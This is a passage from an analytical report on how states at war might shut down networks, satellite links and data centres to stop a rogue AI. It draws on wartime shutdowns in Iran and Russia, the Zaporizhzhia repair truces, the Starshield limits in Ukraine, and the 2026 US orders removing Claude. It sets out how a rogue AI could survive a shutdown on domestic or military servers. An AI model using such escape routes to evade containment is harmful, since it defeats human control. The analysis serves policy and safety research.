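Iran's government went further than Russia's and cut almost the whole country off from the global internet. Iran's communications ministry announced temporary restrictions on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its air offensive, and tightened them on 18 June, according to the Internet Society. From then until 21 June, almost no data passed between Iran and other countries, according to measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks reported in Worldcrunch.

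Officials gave several military reasons for the shutdown. A government spokeswoman quoted by Security Affairs said many enemy drones were controlled through the internet and that hackers had broken into a cryptocurrency exchange. A cyberattack had also hit Bank Sepah, a major Iranian bank. The ministry spoke of the enemy's "abuse" of Iran's communication network, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Shuts Down Internet in Bid to Tackle Mounting Cyber Attacks* (2025). Iran also jammed satellite navigation, which the information minister said was meant to stop Israeli drones.

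These reasons have some basis, since the attacks on Iranian institutions were real and hackers abroad need a connection to reach their targets. An article in Deccan Herald casts doubt on whether the restrictions did much to hinder Israeli intelligence, but a government under bombardment might value even a modest hindrance.

The restrictions did not begin and end with the danger, though, which suggests that defence was not their main purpose. The war lasted 12 days, but New Lines Magazine reports that the disruption lasted several weeks. In January 2026 the government cut internet access nationwide for about seven days during a wave of protests. When another war began soon afterwards, ordinary users lost access for about 88 days. Restrictions continued even after that, and Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, found that users still had great difficulty reaching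 Instagram and TikTok in late June.

Filter.Watch's *Iran's Digital Clampdown* (2025), published by a group that monitors Iranian internet policy, reports that after the June war access depended on a user's category and political loyalty. Sorting users by loyalty does not protect a network from Israeli hackers, which suggests that the restrictions also served political control. In a later report, Filter.Watch describes the 2025 operation as a "stealth blackout", which cut the population off in planned stages while the network still looked normal to observers abroad. In June 2025 the government's spokeswoman cited psychological warfare as well as cyberattacks, according to Iran International's *Iran justifies Internet restrictions amid 'psychological and cyber' threats* (2025).

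So defence probably explains when the 2025 restrictions began, but control of the population explains much better how long they lasted and who got access back. The restrictions also put civilians in the same danger as in Russia. In *A Day Later, Watchdog Says Iranians Still Largely Cut Off From Internet*, Sharifi describes people struggling to find information while under air attack.

Vermeer thought that the United States could perhaps isolate its own part of the internet. Iran's blackouts show that this is technically possible in a large country and that a government can keep it up for nearly three months. But Iran had spent many years preparing, and a country whose banks and companies rely on foreign cloud services would find it much harder.

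Isolation would also help Iran less against a rogue AI than against Israel. Cutting the connection stops a hacker in Tel Aviv from directing a program inside an Iranian bank, and a pilot abroad from controlling a drone. A rogue AI already running on Iranian machines would need no outside operator, so it could keep using any domestic networks left on for government use.

### Silencing radio stations to confuse bombers

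The United States once planned a shutdown on the same principle as Russia's. Bomber crews could find a city by flying towards its radio signals, as Japanese pilots did with a Honolulu station when they attacked Pearl Harbor. Under CONELRAD, a plan in force from 1951 to 1963, American television stations and most radio stations would have gone off the air when Soviet bombers approached. Selected stations would have taken turns broadcasting civil defence instructions on two AM frequencies, 640 and 1240 kilohertz, so that no transmitter stayed on long enough to serve as a beacon. The planners therefore considered public warnings in advance, which many Russian regions apparently did not. The Soviet Union never attacked, so the plan was never used. It also became much less useful once the main threat was missiles, which don't need a radio station to find a city.

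### A nuclear plant between two armies

In all these cases the government hoped that a shutdown would hurt its enemy. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine is different because an accident there could harm both sides. The plant is Europe's largest, with six reactors and a capacity of 5.7 gigawatts. Russian forces seized it in early March 2022. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plant's Ukrainian staff kept reactors running for another six months despite constant shelling.

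A reactor that has stopped producing electricity still needs power, because pumps must keep cooling the fuel. Normally the plant draws this power from the grid. By early September 2022 the fighting had damaged every line connecting the plant to the Ukrainian system, and for three days the last working reactor, unit 6, ran at very low output just to supply the plant. On the evening of 10 September engineers restored one line. At 3:41 the next morning Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, disconnected the reactor so it could cool down.

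Energoatom's *Zaporizhzhya NPP is completely shut down* (2022) explains the timing. With one line working, the plant could draw its electricity from the grid instead of from the reactor. The company thought the line was quite likely to fail again and wanted the reactor in its safest state first. If the line failed, diesel generators would power the pumps for as long as the fuel and the machines lasted. The owners had already been discussing a shutdown because of the power problems, according to Michigan Public (2022).

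Shutting down unit 6 only partly resembles the decision a state would face over a rogue AI, which is whether to give up something it badly needs in wartime to prevent a disaster. Ukraine kept the reactors running through six months of danger, while they could still supply the country, and in the last three days unit 6 had supplied nobody outside the plant. Ukraine did give up the electricity that unit 6 might have sent through the repaired line for as long as that line survived, but this was far less than the plant's capacity suggests.

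The shutdown may have hurt Russia more than Ukraine. Davenport (2022), in *Ukraine Shuts Down Zaporizhzhia*, judged that Russia had an interest in keeping the plant working. Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, said the Russians had shown his staff a plan to connect it to the grid in occupied Crimea, which he called a "crazy idea". Energoatom described the shutdown as a safety measure, and nothing in the record contradicts this. But a reactor in cold shutdown was of no use to the occupiers, so the safest choice was also fairly good for Ukraine's war effort.

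Ukraine blamed Russian shelling for the broken lines. Russia denied attacking the plant and said Ukraine was shelling it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sent a team, and its board passed a resolution, by 26 votes to 2 with seven abstentions, calling on Russia to stop its actions against Ukrainian nuclear sites. Alexey Likhachev, the head of Russia's nuclear corporation Rosatom, replied that politics had influenced the agency and that it knew perfectly well who was behind the attacks. More than four years later, Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) noted that the two sides still routinely blamed each other.

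### Truces to repair the power lines

Russia and Ukraine have nevertheless cooperated at the plant many times. All six reactors are off, but their fuel and the spent fuel in storage still need cooling. Davenport (2025), in *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia*, reports the IAEA's warning that fuel could melt and release radiation if the diesel generators failed and power did not return quickly. The IAEA's *Update 343* states that the plant had ten high-voltage lines before the war. By late 2026 it depended on one, and when that line failed, the two armies had to let someone repair it.

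The IAEA arranges repairs to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's power lines through a local ceasefire. In October 2025, after weeks of negotiation (World Nuclear News, *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after 30 days*), Russia and Ukraine accepted its proposal for two small ceasefire zones on opposite sides of the front. After specialists cleared mines, each side's technicians repaired a line on their side. IAEA staff based at the plant watched the work on the damaged section there.

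The ninth such ceasefire began on 5 December 2026. That morning, Likhachev said that Russian operators were working with Ukrainian specialists (Xinhua, *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*, 2026). Late the same day, Energoatom reported that the plant was back on Ukraine's grid (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid*, 2026). The table shows three occasions when the plant had lost all outside power.

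| Outside power lost | Ceasefire and repairs began | Power restored | Wait for the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2025 | 18 October 2025 | 23 October 2025 | 25 days |
| 20 August 2026 | 5 September 2026 | 7 September 2026 | 16 days |
| 25 November 2026 | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 | 10 days |

The waits became shorter, perhaps because everyone involved had more practice, although three cases are too few to be sure. Power had to be restored before the generators ran out of diesel. By early September 2026 they had little more than a week's supply, and staff were running the cooling pumps only part of the time, as the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Even then, The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine’s occupied nuclear plant* (2026)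 reported that repairing the line might not restore power, because the Russian and Ukrainian authorities were in dispute.

In November staff again saved fuel by switching off the heating and two of the four generators that had started automatically, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). On 1 December the plant reported a delivery of diesel, apparently its first since March.

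These truces are the best evidence that enemies can cooperate against a common danger during a major war. Neither government had to take the other's word about the danger, because everyone understands what happens to nuclear fuel without cooling, anyone could see that the line was down, and IAEA staff were already living at the site. An honest warning about a rogue AI would have none of these advantages unless the two states had prepared for it, perhaps by giving a neutral team of engineers access to data centres on both sides beforehand.

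The truces also required little of either side. Each stopped fighting in a small area for a few days and kept all its weapons, while a joint shutdown would require both armies to give up systems they were using along the whole front. The two sides stopped only long enough to repair the line, then resumed the fighting near it that caused the outages. The plant had lost all outside power ten times by September 2025, and this happened another 18 times over the next 14 months.

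The time needed to negotiate is a further difficulty. If an AI spread fast enough to halve the benefit of a shutdown every week, as the earlier examples assumed, a ten-day negotiation would raise the pL needed to escape the prisoner's dilemma from 143 to about 385. After 25 days the threshold would be about 1,700. The total loss in those examples was 1,000, so even states certain of the threat would remain in the dilemma. The IAEA needed ten days to negotiate over a few kilometres of front line, even with a mediator both sides already knew and a procedure they had already used eight times.

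### What states switched off and what they kept

| Case | Switched off | Kept running | Duration | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, since May 2025 | Mobile internet, region by region | Most fixed lines, usually calls, approved websites | Hours to weeks; in two regions, until the war ends | To hinder enemy drones |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | The public's access to the global internet | Access for favoured users | Weeks in 2025; about 88 days in 2026 | In 2025, to block cyberattacks, drones and spies |
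| CONELRAD (plan only) | Television and most radio | Two frequencies for civil defence | The length of an air raid | To deny bombers a beacon |
| Zaporizhzhia, since September 2022 | The last working reactor | Cooling pumps | More than four years | To prevent a nuclear accident |

In the first three cases officials expected a military gain. The model's military cost was therefore negative, and a shutdown could be worthwhile even if it protected nobody from a catastrophe. We can't infer from these cases how much fighting power a government would give up, but they are evidence about civil cost, because governments at war imposed substantial harm on their own people, for months at a time, for a benefit that many experts doubt. If harm to civilians were the only obstacle to stopping a rogue AI, a state at war would probably accept it more readily than the players in RAND's exercise, who worried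 about social and economic damage even in peacetime.

Zaporizhzhia is the only case in which the purpose of the shutdown was to avert a common danger. The military loss there was close to zero because the enemy held the plant and the reactor had stopped supplying the country. No government in the table switched off something its own forces needed.

These governments never faced a threat that called for such a sacrifice, which is a simpler explanation for that pattern than a refusal by states at war to make one. Drones, hackers and bombers give a state reason to cut whatever the enemy is using, but not to disable its own air defences. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because journalists and monitoring groups notice when a city loses its mobile internet, whereas an army that isolated an infected network would try to hide it. Both governments that cut their networks were authoritarian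 and had strong political reasons to do it. A democracy facing the same drones might have left its networks on.

The cases support the narrower prediction that a state at war trying to stop a rogue AI would probably first switch off something it can spare, such as public networks or connections abroad, while its forces keep their computers. In the earlier model, this partial shutdown achieves almost nothing if the AI has reached military systems.

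A shutdown would also do little to convince an enemy. A first move reassures an enemy only if a state that was lying would rarely make it, and Russia has cut mobile internet somewhere in the country almost every day since June 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. If Moscow announced that the next shutdown was meant to contain a rogue AI, it would look to Kyiv like the thousands before it.

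## Observation: what forces lose when networks and data centres fail

None of those governments switched off a system that its own army was fighting with. But outsiders have sometimes cut off such systems without the army's consent, and the results give a rough measure of what an army loses. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian soldiers found that their satellite links failed when a drone or vehicle moved too fast. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites figures from the open-source project Oko Gora that put that day's count of hits on Russian equipment 71% below the average for the previous month.

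Such cases can't show whether a state would accept the loss, because Ukraine had no choice. A planned shutdown may also do less harm than these cases suggest, since a government that switches off its own systems can warn its units first.

### How the satellite links guide drones

Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, which provides internet through small portable terminals. Starshield is a version for governments and armed forces. Kuragina reports that Ukraine had about 200,000 Starlink terminals by the autumn of 2025. Pentagon contracts signed by the end of 2024 covered Starshield access for only about 3,000 terminals, though the number may have grown since. The October limits applied to Starshield, so ordinary Starlink could still connect command posts and artillery crews.

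A mid-range strike drone carries a satellite terminal that sends live video to the operator and receives steering commands, so it can fly far beyond the range of the operator's own radio. In *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, Altman (2026) reports that Starlink terminals helped one Ukrainian corps reach targets up to 150 miles (240 kilometres) away. The video also lets the operator hit a lorry that has moved since the drone took off.

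The new limit was nominally 100 miles (161 kilometres) per hour, but some terminals lost their connection at only 72 kilometres per hour, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Arms Trends in Ukraine*. The link could disappear for 10 to 20 seconds while the drone kept flying. At 161 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 450 to 900 metres in that time, and the operator cannot see or steer.

NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* cites a commander who told The New York Times that video feeds stopped while drones were on their way to Russian targets, and that the troops lost more than $1 million worth of aircraft. The interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russia's Geran attack drones had a problem with speed. Some Gerans have jet engines, and an interceptor that must fly slowly to stay connected may never catch one.

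Kuragina cites a representative of one drone brigade who said that units had to keep testing how fast they could fly their drones without losing the link. Flying slower kept the picture but made the drones easier for Russian gunners to hit.

Part of the service soon returned. On 15 October a defence ministry source said that the links worked on the move again, although the formal speed limit remained (The Record, *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*). On 23 October Ukrainian defence officials still denied President Trump's claim that the limits were over (Euronews, *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims, defence officials say*, 2026). The ministry announced on 24 October that they had been lifted (Ravid, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, 2026).

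On 12 November President Zelensky said the limits were back along the entire front line and over occupied territory. A SpaceX official told Altman that this was false and that nothing had changed. Zelensky was still complaining about them on 24 November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026).

### How much fighting power Ukraine lost

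The 71% figure covers a single day. Such counts usually depend on the videos that units publish, and a unit whose video feed has failed has less to publish even if its drone hits something. Strikes also vary daily with the weather and the number of targets. That same week, the US administration blamed the weather for a gap in the missile warnings it gave Ukraine, and bad weather can ground drones too. The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, but the timing and the soldiers' accounts make it very likely that the limits caused much of the fall.

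The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, looked at a longer period and found a much smaller effect on air defence, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). An anonymous Ukrainian official quoted in Ravid's *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (2026) gave a third set of figures.

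| Measure | Before the limits | During the limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded hits on Russian equipment, 14 October | Average of the previous month | 71% lower | One day, and dependent on what observers could record |
| Share of Russian jet drones intercepted, 14–24 October | 77% | About 74% | Includes days when the links had partly recovered |
| Restrictions on missions, 10–12 November | – | 10%, then 50%, then every mission failing | One official's statement, with no definition of a mission |

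When the interception rate for jet drones fell from 77% to 74%, the number getting through rose from 23 to 26 of every 100, an increase of about 13%. Zelensky blamed the November limits for strikes that reached their targets. But Ukraine's air defence did not collapse in October. Units had other ways to shoot drones down, and much of the service had returned after the first day.

Attacks on Russian forces also continued. According to the Ukrainian news digest *ЗСУ завдали ударів по об'єктах Росії попри перебої зі Starlink/StarShield* (h.ua, 2026), Ukraine's General Staff reported hits on a drone base in Donetsk, a command post in Crimea and several depots on 22 October and the following night, while some links were still failing at certain speeds. A general staff has good reason to play down a weakness, and a list of successful strikes doesn't show how many failed. But the list makes it unlikely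 that the limits stopped such attacks altogether.

The November claim that every mission was failing is even harder to assess. The military analyst Rob Lee told Altman that Russian forces were intercepting more of the mid-range drones, which had to fly below their top speed. Lee thought it was too early to judge the effect on the battlefield. The official may have meant only missions that needed high speeds.

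The earlier model used a single value for military harm, however long the shutdown lasted. The October figures suggest that for tactical links the first day could be the worst, because crews lose drones already in the air and haven't yet learned what still works. A two-day shutdown might therefore cause much more than a fifth of the military harm of a ten-day one. Warning the crews would save the drones in flight, but it wouldn't restore the interceptors' speed.

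A complete shutdown of the links would also do more harm than these figures suggest, because the October limits left stationary terminals working. One artillery soldier said that live video from a reconnaissance drone let a crew start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes, according to Kuragina. Without it, the crew would have to wait for someone to relay the target's coordinates, and its fire would be slower and less accurate.

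### Who imposed the limits, and why

Nobody accepted responsibility for restricting Starshield. Musk said the US military and President Trump controlled access to it, but Trump denied ordering the restriction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also denied that Washington had given an order, and said the provider's terms of service allowed it to make such decisions, according to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026).

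Anonymous sources also disagree about who gave the order. Banco and Slattery (2026) traced it to the White House in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A few days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given it. According to the Journal's account, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026), both Musk and Trump were angry about Ukrainian attacks on Russian diesel refineries, and Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices. Sources in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributed the decision to Musk.

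These accounts could be partly compatible, since someone in the White House might have asked for a limit and Musk might have ordered it. Political pressure is a plausible motive, because both rounds of limits came while Washington was trying to broker a ceasefire or a peace deal, and the second began shortly before Trump's envoys met President Putin. But no one has published an order or an official explanation, so the motive remains unproven.

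Ukraine could measure how quickly its links failed and could telephone the United States, a friendly government, but it still couldn't find out who had made the decision. If a rogue AI tampered with a military network during a war, officials would probably find it even harder to identify who was responsible, and they might spend the first days accusing their supplier.

Kryzhanivska reports that, in the same affair, Ukraine suspended its strikes on Russian energy infrastructure in response to an American ceasefire request, and that Russia did not reciprocate. Ukraine could resume its strikes whenever it liked, but a state that had shut down its own networks at an enemy's request might find it harder to recover if the enemy did not reciprocate.

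### When Russian units lost Starlink

Russian forces had also been using Starlink, without SpaceX's approval, and had fitted terminals to some of their Molniya attack drones. In January 2026 Ukraine was working with SpaceX to stop this, and in early February SpaceX cut off terminals that were not on a Ukrainian register.

The effect may have extended to territory. That month, the news agency AFP published an analysis of ISW data which found that Ukraine had recaptured 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, almost as much as Russia had gained in all of December. Ukraine's later losses were in strikes and interceptions, and nobody has linked the October limits to a comparable loss of ground.

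Several differences could explain this. Russian units lost their connection completely, while Ukrainian units lost it only above a certain speed. Ukraine had also helped to arrange the Russian cut-off, so its commanders knew about it in advance and could prepare to attack. There is no sign that Russia had similar notice in October. But Ukraine might have gained some of this ground anyway, since territory can change hands for many reasons in five days.

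If advance knowledge did make the difference, a state has particular reason to fear shutting down at its enemy's request. The enemy would know the hour the links would fail and could have its assault troops waiting. A state that shut down unannounced, on its own initiative, might gain a day or two before the enemy understood what had happened, but secrecy would rule out arranging a joint shutdown.

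Before February, both armies used SpaceX's satellite links, though only Ukraine had permission. SpaceX could in principle have cut off both sides at once, so neither government would have needed to trust the other to comply. A supplier in that position could enforce one part of a joint shutdown in a future war, but only if both sides still relied on it and believed it was neutral. After October, Ukraine would have reason to doubt SpaceX's neutrality.

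### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data and other resources hosted only at two of the facilities. It said most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible.

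Russia and Ukraine have also attacked each other's data centres. Ukraine described its October 2026 strikes on Yandex, a company often compared to Google, as a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian sites. The damage from the Russian strikes is less well documented than the effects of Ukraine's strikes. Ukraine had copied many government databases to foreign cloud providers after the 2022 invasion, which should have made local data centres less critical to the state.

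From 8 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres. The centres in Sasovo and Vladimir stopped operating, and the one in Kaluga lost several modules. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Yandex's email, payment, file storage and taxi services failed, as did news organisations' websites and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood glucose. St Petersburg's Pulkovo airport also had problems. One user who kept all their money in a Yandex account could not buy food, and people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

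Yandex had still not fully restored its services on 12 October, four days after the first strike. The company told customers their money was safe but could not say when everything would work again. Four days without payments or medical monitoring harmed civilians much more than most of Russia's own mobile internet shutdowns did, and the cause was the loss of only three buildings.

None of these accounts describes a Russian unit that could not fight because Yandex was down. The closest thing to a military effect was a reported drop in propaganda. Cybersecurity experts cited by Meduza said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49% of its usual level, and Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media. Others soon disputed Zelensky's claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Bot traffic might also have fallen because the bots' operators had lost ordinary internet services.

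As with Russia's mobile internet shutdowns, the lack of reported military effects is only weak evidence that there were none. The first reports also cover only a few days, so they would not include a shortage of spare parts a month later caused by a supplier losing its order records.

Destroying AI chips could have even slower effects. Yandex trains AI models on its three supercomputers, which are in the data centres that Ukraine hit. They use Nvidia A100 chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Russia is likely to have trouble replacing these chips, but the strikes are unlikely to make much difference to the global AI race. As of 12 October, nobody outside the company knew whether the supercomputers had survived. A state that lost such machines might not feel the military effect until months later, when it lacked a system its engineers would otherwise have developed.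 A shutdown would do less lasting damage because the chips would still be there when the power came back.

In another respect, a shutdown would do more harm than these strikes suggest. Amazon's customers could move to other regions because Amazon had working data centres there, and Yandex had three sites that Ukraine had not hit. If a government shut down every data centre in the country, customers would have to move to foreign providers, which many could not reach if the networks were off too.

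### Tactical links and commercial compute

Ukrainian operators lost drones on the first night of the Starshield limits. Even after several days, the known effects of the data centre strikes were mostly on civilians. The most likely explanation is that a drone in flight needs a constant connection, but an army can often manage for a while without a payroll database or an AI training run.

Armies also differ in how much they use commercial compute. A force that uses a commercial AI model such as Claude in its operations could feel the loss of a data centre within hours, much as Ukrainian crews felt the loss of their satellite links. Yandex mainly serves Russian civilians and businesses, so we may learn little from its losses about what the United States would lose if it switched off its largest cloud providers.

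Still, the contrast suggests that a state at war could first shut down data centres that train AI models or serve civilian customers, and keep tactical links for as long as possible. This would limit the military loss in the first few days, when a shutdown is most likely to stop a rogue AI. It would also remove much of the compute a large AI model needs, though copies running on military servers would survive.

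Under this plan, civilians would be harmed first. Russian civilians lost payment and medical services immediately, while any military harm was too slow or too well hidden to appear in the reports. A government that watched only the front line, and not its hospitals, might therefore think that a data centre shutdown did little harm.

Changes in drone technology could further reduce how much military capability a shutdown would take away. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starshield is to combine several communication channels with more autonomous drones. A drone that can follow a target using its own chip would keep working, at least briefly, after its link failed. The chip is probably too small to run the kind of AI model a government would fear, so leaving it on would give a rogue AI little help. But the autonomous drones would need careful checking before a shutdown,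 because nobody could call them back once the links were off.

Alternatives take time to build, so a state can't buy one in the week that a rogue AI appears. The European Union plans to connect Ukraine to GOVSATCOM, its secure satellite communications system, but Kryzhanivska doubts that this can match Starshield before a planned network of about 300 European satellites becomes operational in 2029.

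### Nuclear command and early warning

In the week of the Starshield limits, the United States also stopped sending Ukraine warnings of ballistic missile launches, which Washington blamed on the weather. Kryzhanivska does not estimate how much this harmed Ukraine. Losing such warnings could be much more dangerous for a nuclear power, and no wartime case shows what would happen if one switched off its own warning system.

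James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *Escalation through Entanglement* (*International Security*, 2018) why these systems are hard to separate from the rest of a war. He uses "entanglement" to mean that nuclear and conventional forces depend on some of the same equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack but can also detect conventional ballistic missiles and help missile defences intercept them. Some communication satellites carry orders to both kinds of force.

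In Acton's main scenario, an enemy attacks such equipment to win a conventional battle, and the victim wrongly interprets the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. The victim might then threaten to use nuclear weapons, or move them in ways that frighten the enemy. Acton also considers a state that fears its nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable and feels pressure to use them before they are lost.

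Acton was writing about enemy attacks. A state that shut down its own shared systems would know who had done it, so the first misunderstanding would be less likely, but the state would still fear becoming vulnerable. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a government that had lost its early-warning data might learn of an attack only when the first warhead exploded. It would also be unsure whether the commanders of its surviving missiles could still receive an order.

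Missile submarines reduce this danger because they are hard for an enemy to find. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government, so retaliation doesn't depend entirely on a working network at home. But according to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks a commander makes before opening the letter is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A British government that shut down its networks to stop an AI would have to make sure its submarines did not mistake the loss of broadcasts for evidence that the country had been destroyed.

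Officers have treated a loss of communications as a possible attack before. On 24 November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with both the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and the air defence headquarters in Colorado. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), bomber crews had prepared to take off by the time an aircraft near Thule reported that the base was intact. A fault at a single telephone switching station had cut lines that were supposed to be independent. The United States and the Soviet Union were not at war, and the failure was brief.

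An enemy could also mistake the shutdown for preparation for an attack. A state planning to damage electronics with a nuclear explosion in space would have good reason to switch off and unplug its own equipment first, and from outside, the start of a shutdown meant to stop a rogue AI could look much the same. An enemy that saw radars stop transmitting and military traffic disappear might put its nuclear forces on alert, and the state that had just shut down would struggle to detect the alert or explain what it was doing.

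The obvious precaution is to leave nuclear command and early warning switched on. As Fearon expects, states can isolate much of their nuclear command from outside networks. Such a system also has little compute for an AI to use, so exempting it would usually weaken the shutdown only slightly. The exemption is harder to grant for equipment that also serves conventional forces. If a satellite and its ground station warn of nuclear attack but also help to shoot down conventional missiles, keeping them on preserves part of the state's conventional fighting power.

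In a joint shutdown, each side would want to know which of the other's systems were exempt and what else those systems could do. A full shutdown has the advantage that any data centre still running would break the agreement. If both sides had a list of nuclear exceptions, a running data centre might be legitimate, but to prove it, a state would have to show an enemy how it controls its nuclear weapons.

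## Observation: AI systems that the US government ordered off in 2026

In 2026 the US government itself twice ordered AI systems out of use, whereas in the previous cases outsiders cut the satellite links and destroyed the data centres. One of the AI systems was helping American forces plan strikes on Iran. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These orders show how hard it is to remove an AI that an army already uses, but neither shows how leaders would act if an AI threatened their country's survival, because the first came from a contract dispute and the second from export policy.

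### The Pentagon's preference for speed

The contract dispute followed from a policy adopted in January. In a strategy memorandum (2026) for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Hegseth directed the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that military AI would be a race and that the department should treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

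"Alignment" usually means that an AI does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and his paragraph is about how quickly the department adopts AI, so he might have meant agreement among its offices. If he meant the usual sense, he was judging that delay would harm the armed forces more than misbehaving AI would. But that judgement concerns everyday use, when the chance of a catastrophe (p in the earlier model) looks low. Someone who agreed with it could still favor shutting down an AI that was plainly out of control.

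Other instructions in the memorandum affect how much harm a shutdown would do. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find faults. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, so units may get less practice at fighting without it. He also told programme managers to build systems whose parts can be swapped for another supplier's. This should make it easier to remove one faulty model, but it wouldn't help an army that had to do without AI altogether.

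### The order against Claude

Hegseth also wanted every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the court's summary in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company considered Claude unready for safe use in either. The Pentagon set a deadline of Friday 27 February, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the exceptions.

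Trump then ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", in a social media post quoted in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). But he gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

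On the same day, Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The Pentagon usually reserves this label for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to their defence work.

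### Claude during the strikes on Iran

Within hours of Trump's post, the United States used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). This did not breach the order, because the six months had just begun.

The US military used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, its software for selecting targets and planning strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites reports by the Guardian and The Washington Post that Maven draws on satellites, surveillance feeds and other classified data. The Defense Department would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether it was still using Claude in the war, citing operational security. The evidence for Claude's role comes from the press, but several major newspapers reported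 it, and the Pentagon's later efforts to remove Claude from its systems are consistent with their accounts.

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and about 5,000 a day with them. If removing them returned Maven to its old rate, it would lose 80% of this capacity. Fighting power would fall by less, because an air campaign also needs aircraft, bombs and crews, and because Claude was only one of the models. Manson also warned that the process had become so fast that people were losing the ability to check it, so the extra targets may include more mistakes.

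The six-month phase-out let the government avoid choosing between punishing Anthropic and keeping Maven at full speed during the first strikes, but the government would not have six months to deal with a rogue AI.

### Seven months to remove one model

On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News reported that the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Anthropic's Claude may have had no part in launching weapons, since such systems may include planning and maintenance software. Even so, if a government exempted its nuclear systems from a shutdown because it assumed they contained no advanced AI, that assumption might be wrong.

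Davies allowed exemptions only for missions where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This rule is sensible for changing suppliers but could be dangerous in an emergency, because it would leave a rogue AI running where the armed forces depended on it most and where it could probably do the most harm.

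Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos that the final deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Each level of the hierarchy also took time to write its own instructions. The Air Force issued an order less than a page long on 21 May. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 132 days after Hegseth's announcement, though some contractors had apparently heard earlier.

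Contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application sends requests to Anthropic. The laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report any use of Claude and another month to remove it. The players in RAND's rogue AI exercise wanted a list of systems to unplug but did not have one. The Pentagon had to compile such a list for a single known supplier whose software was not evading detection.

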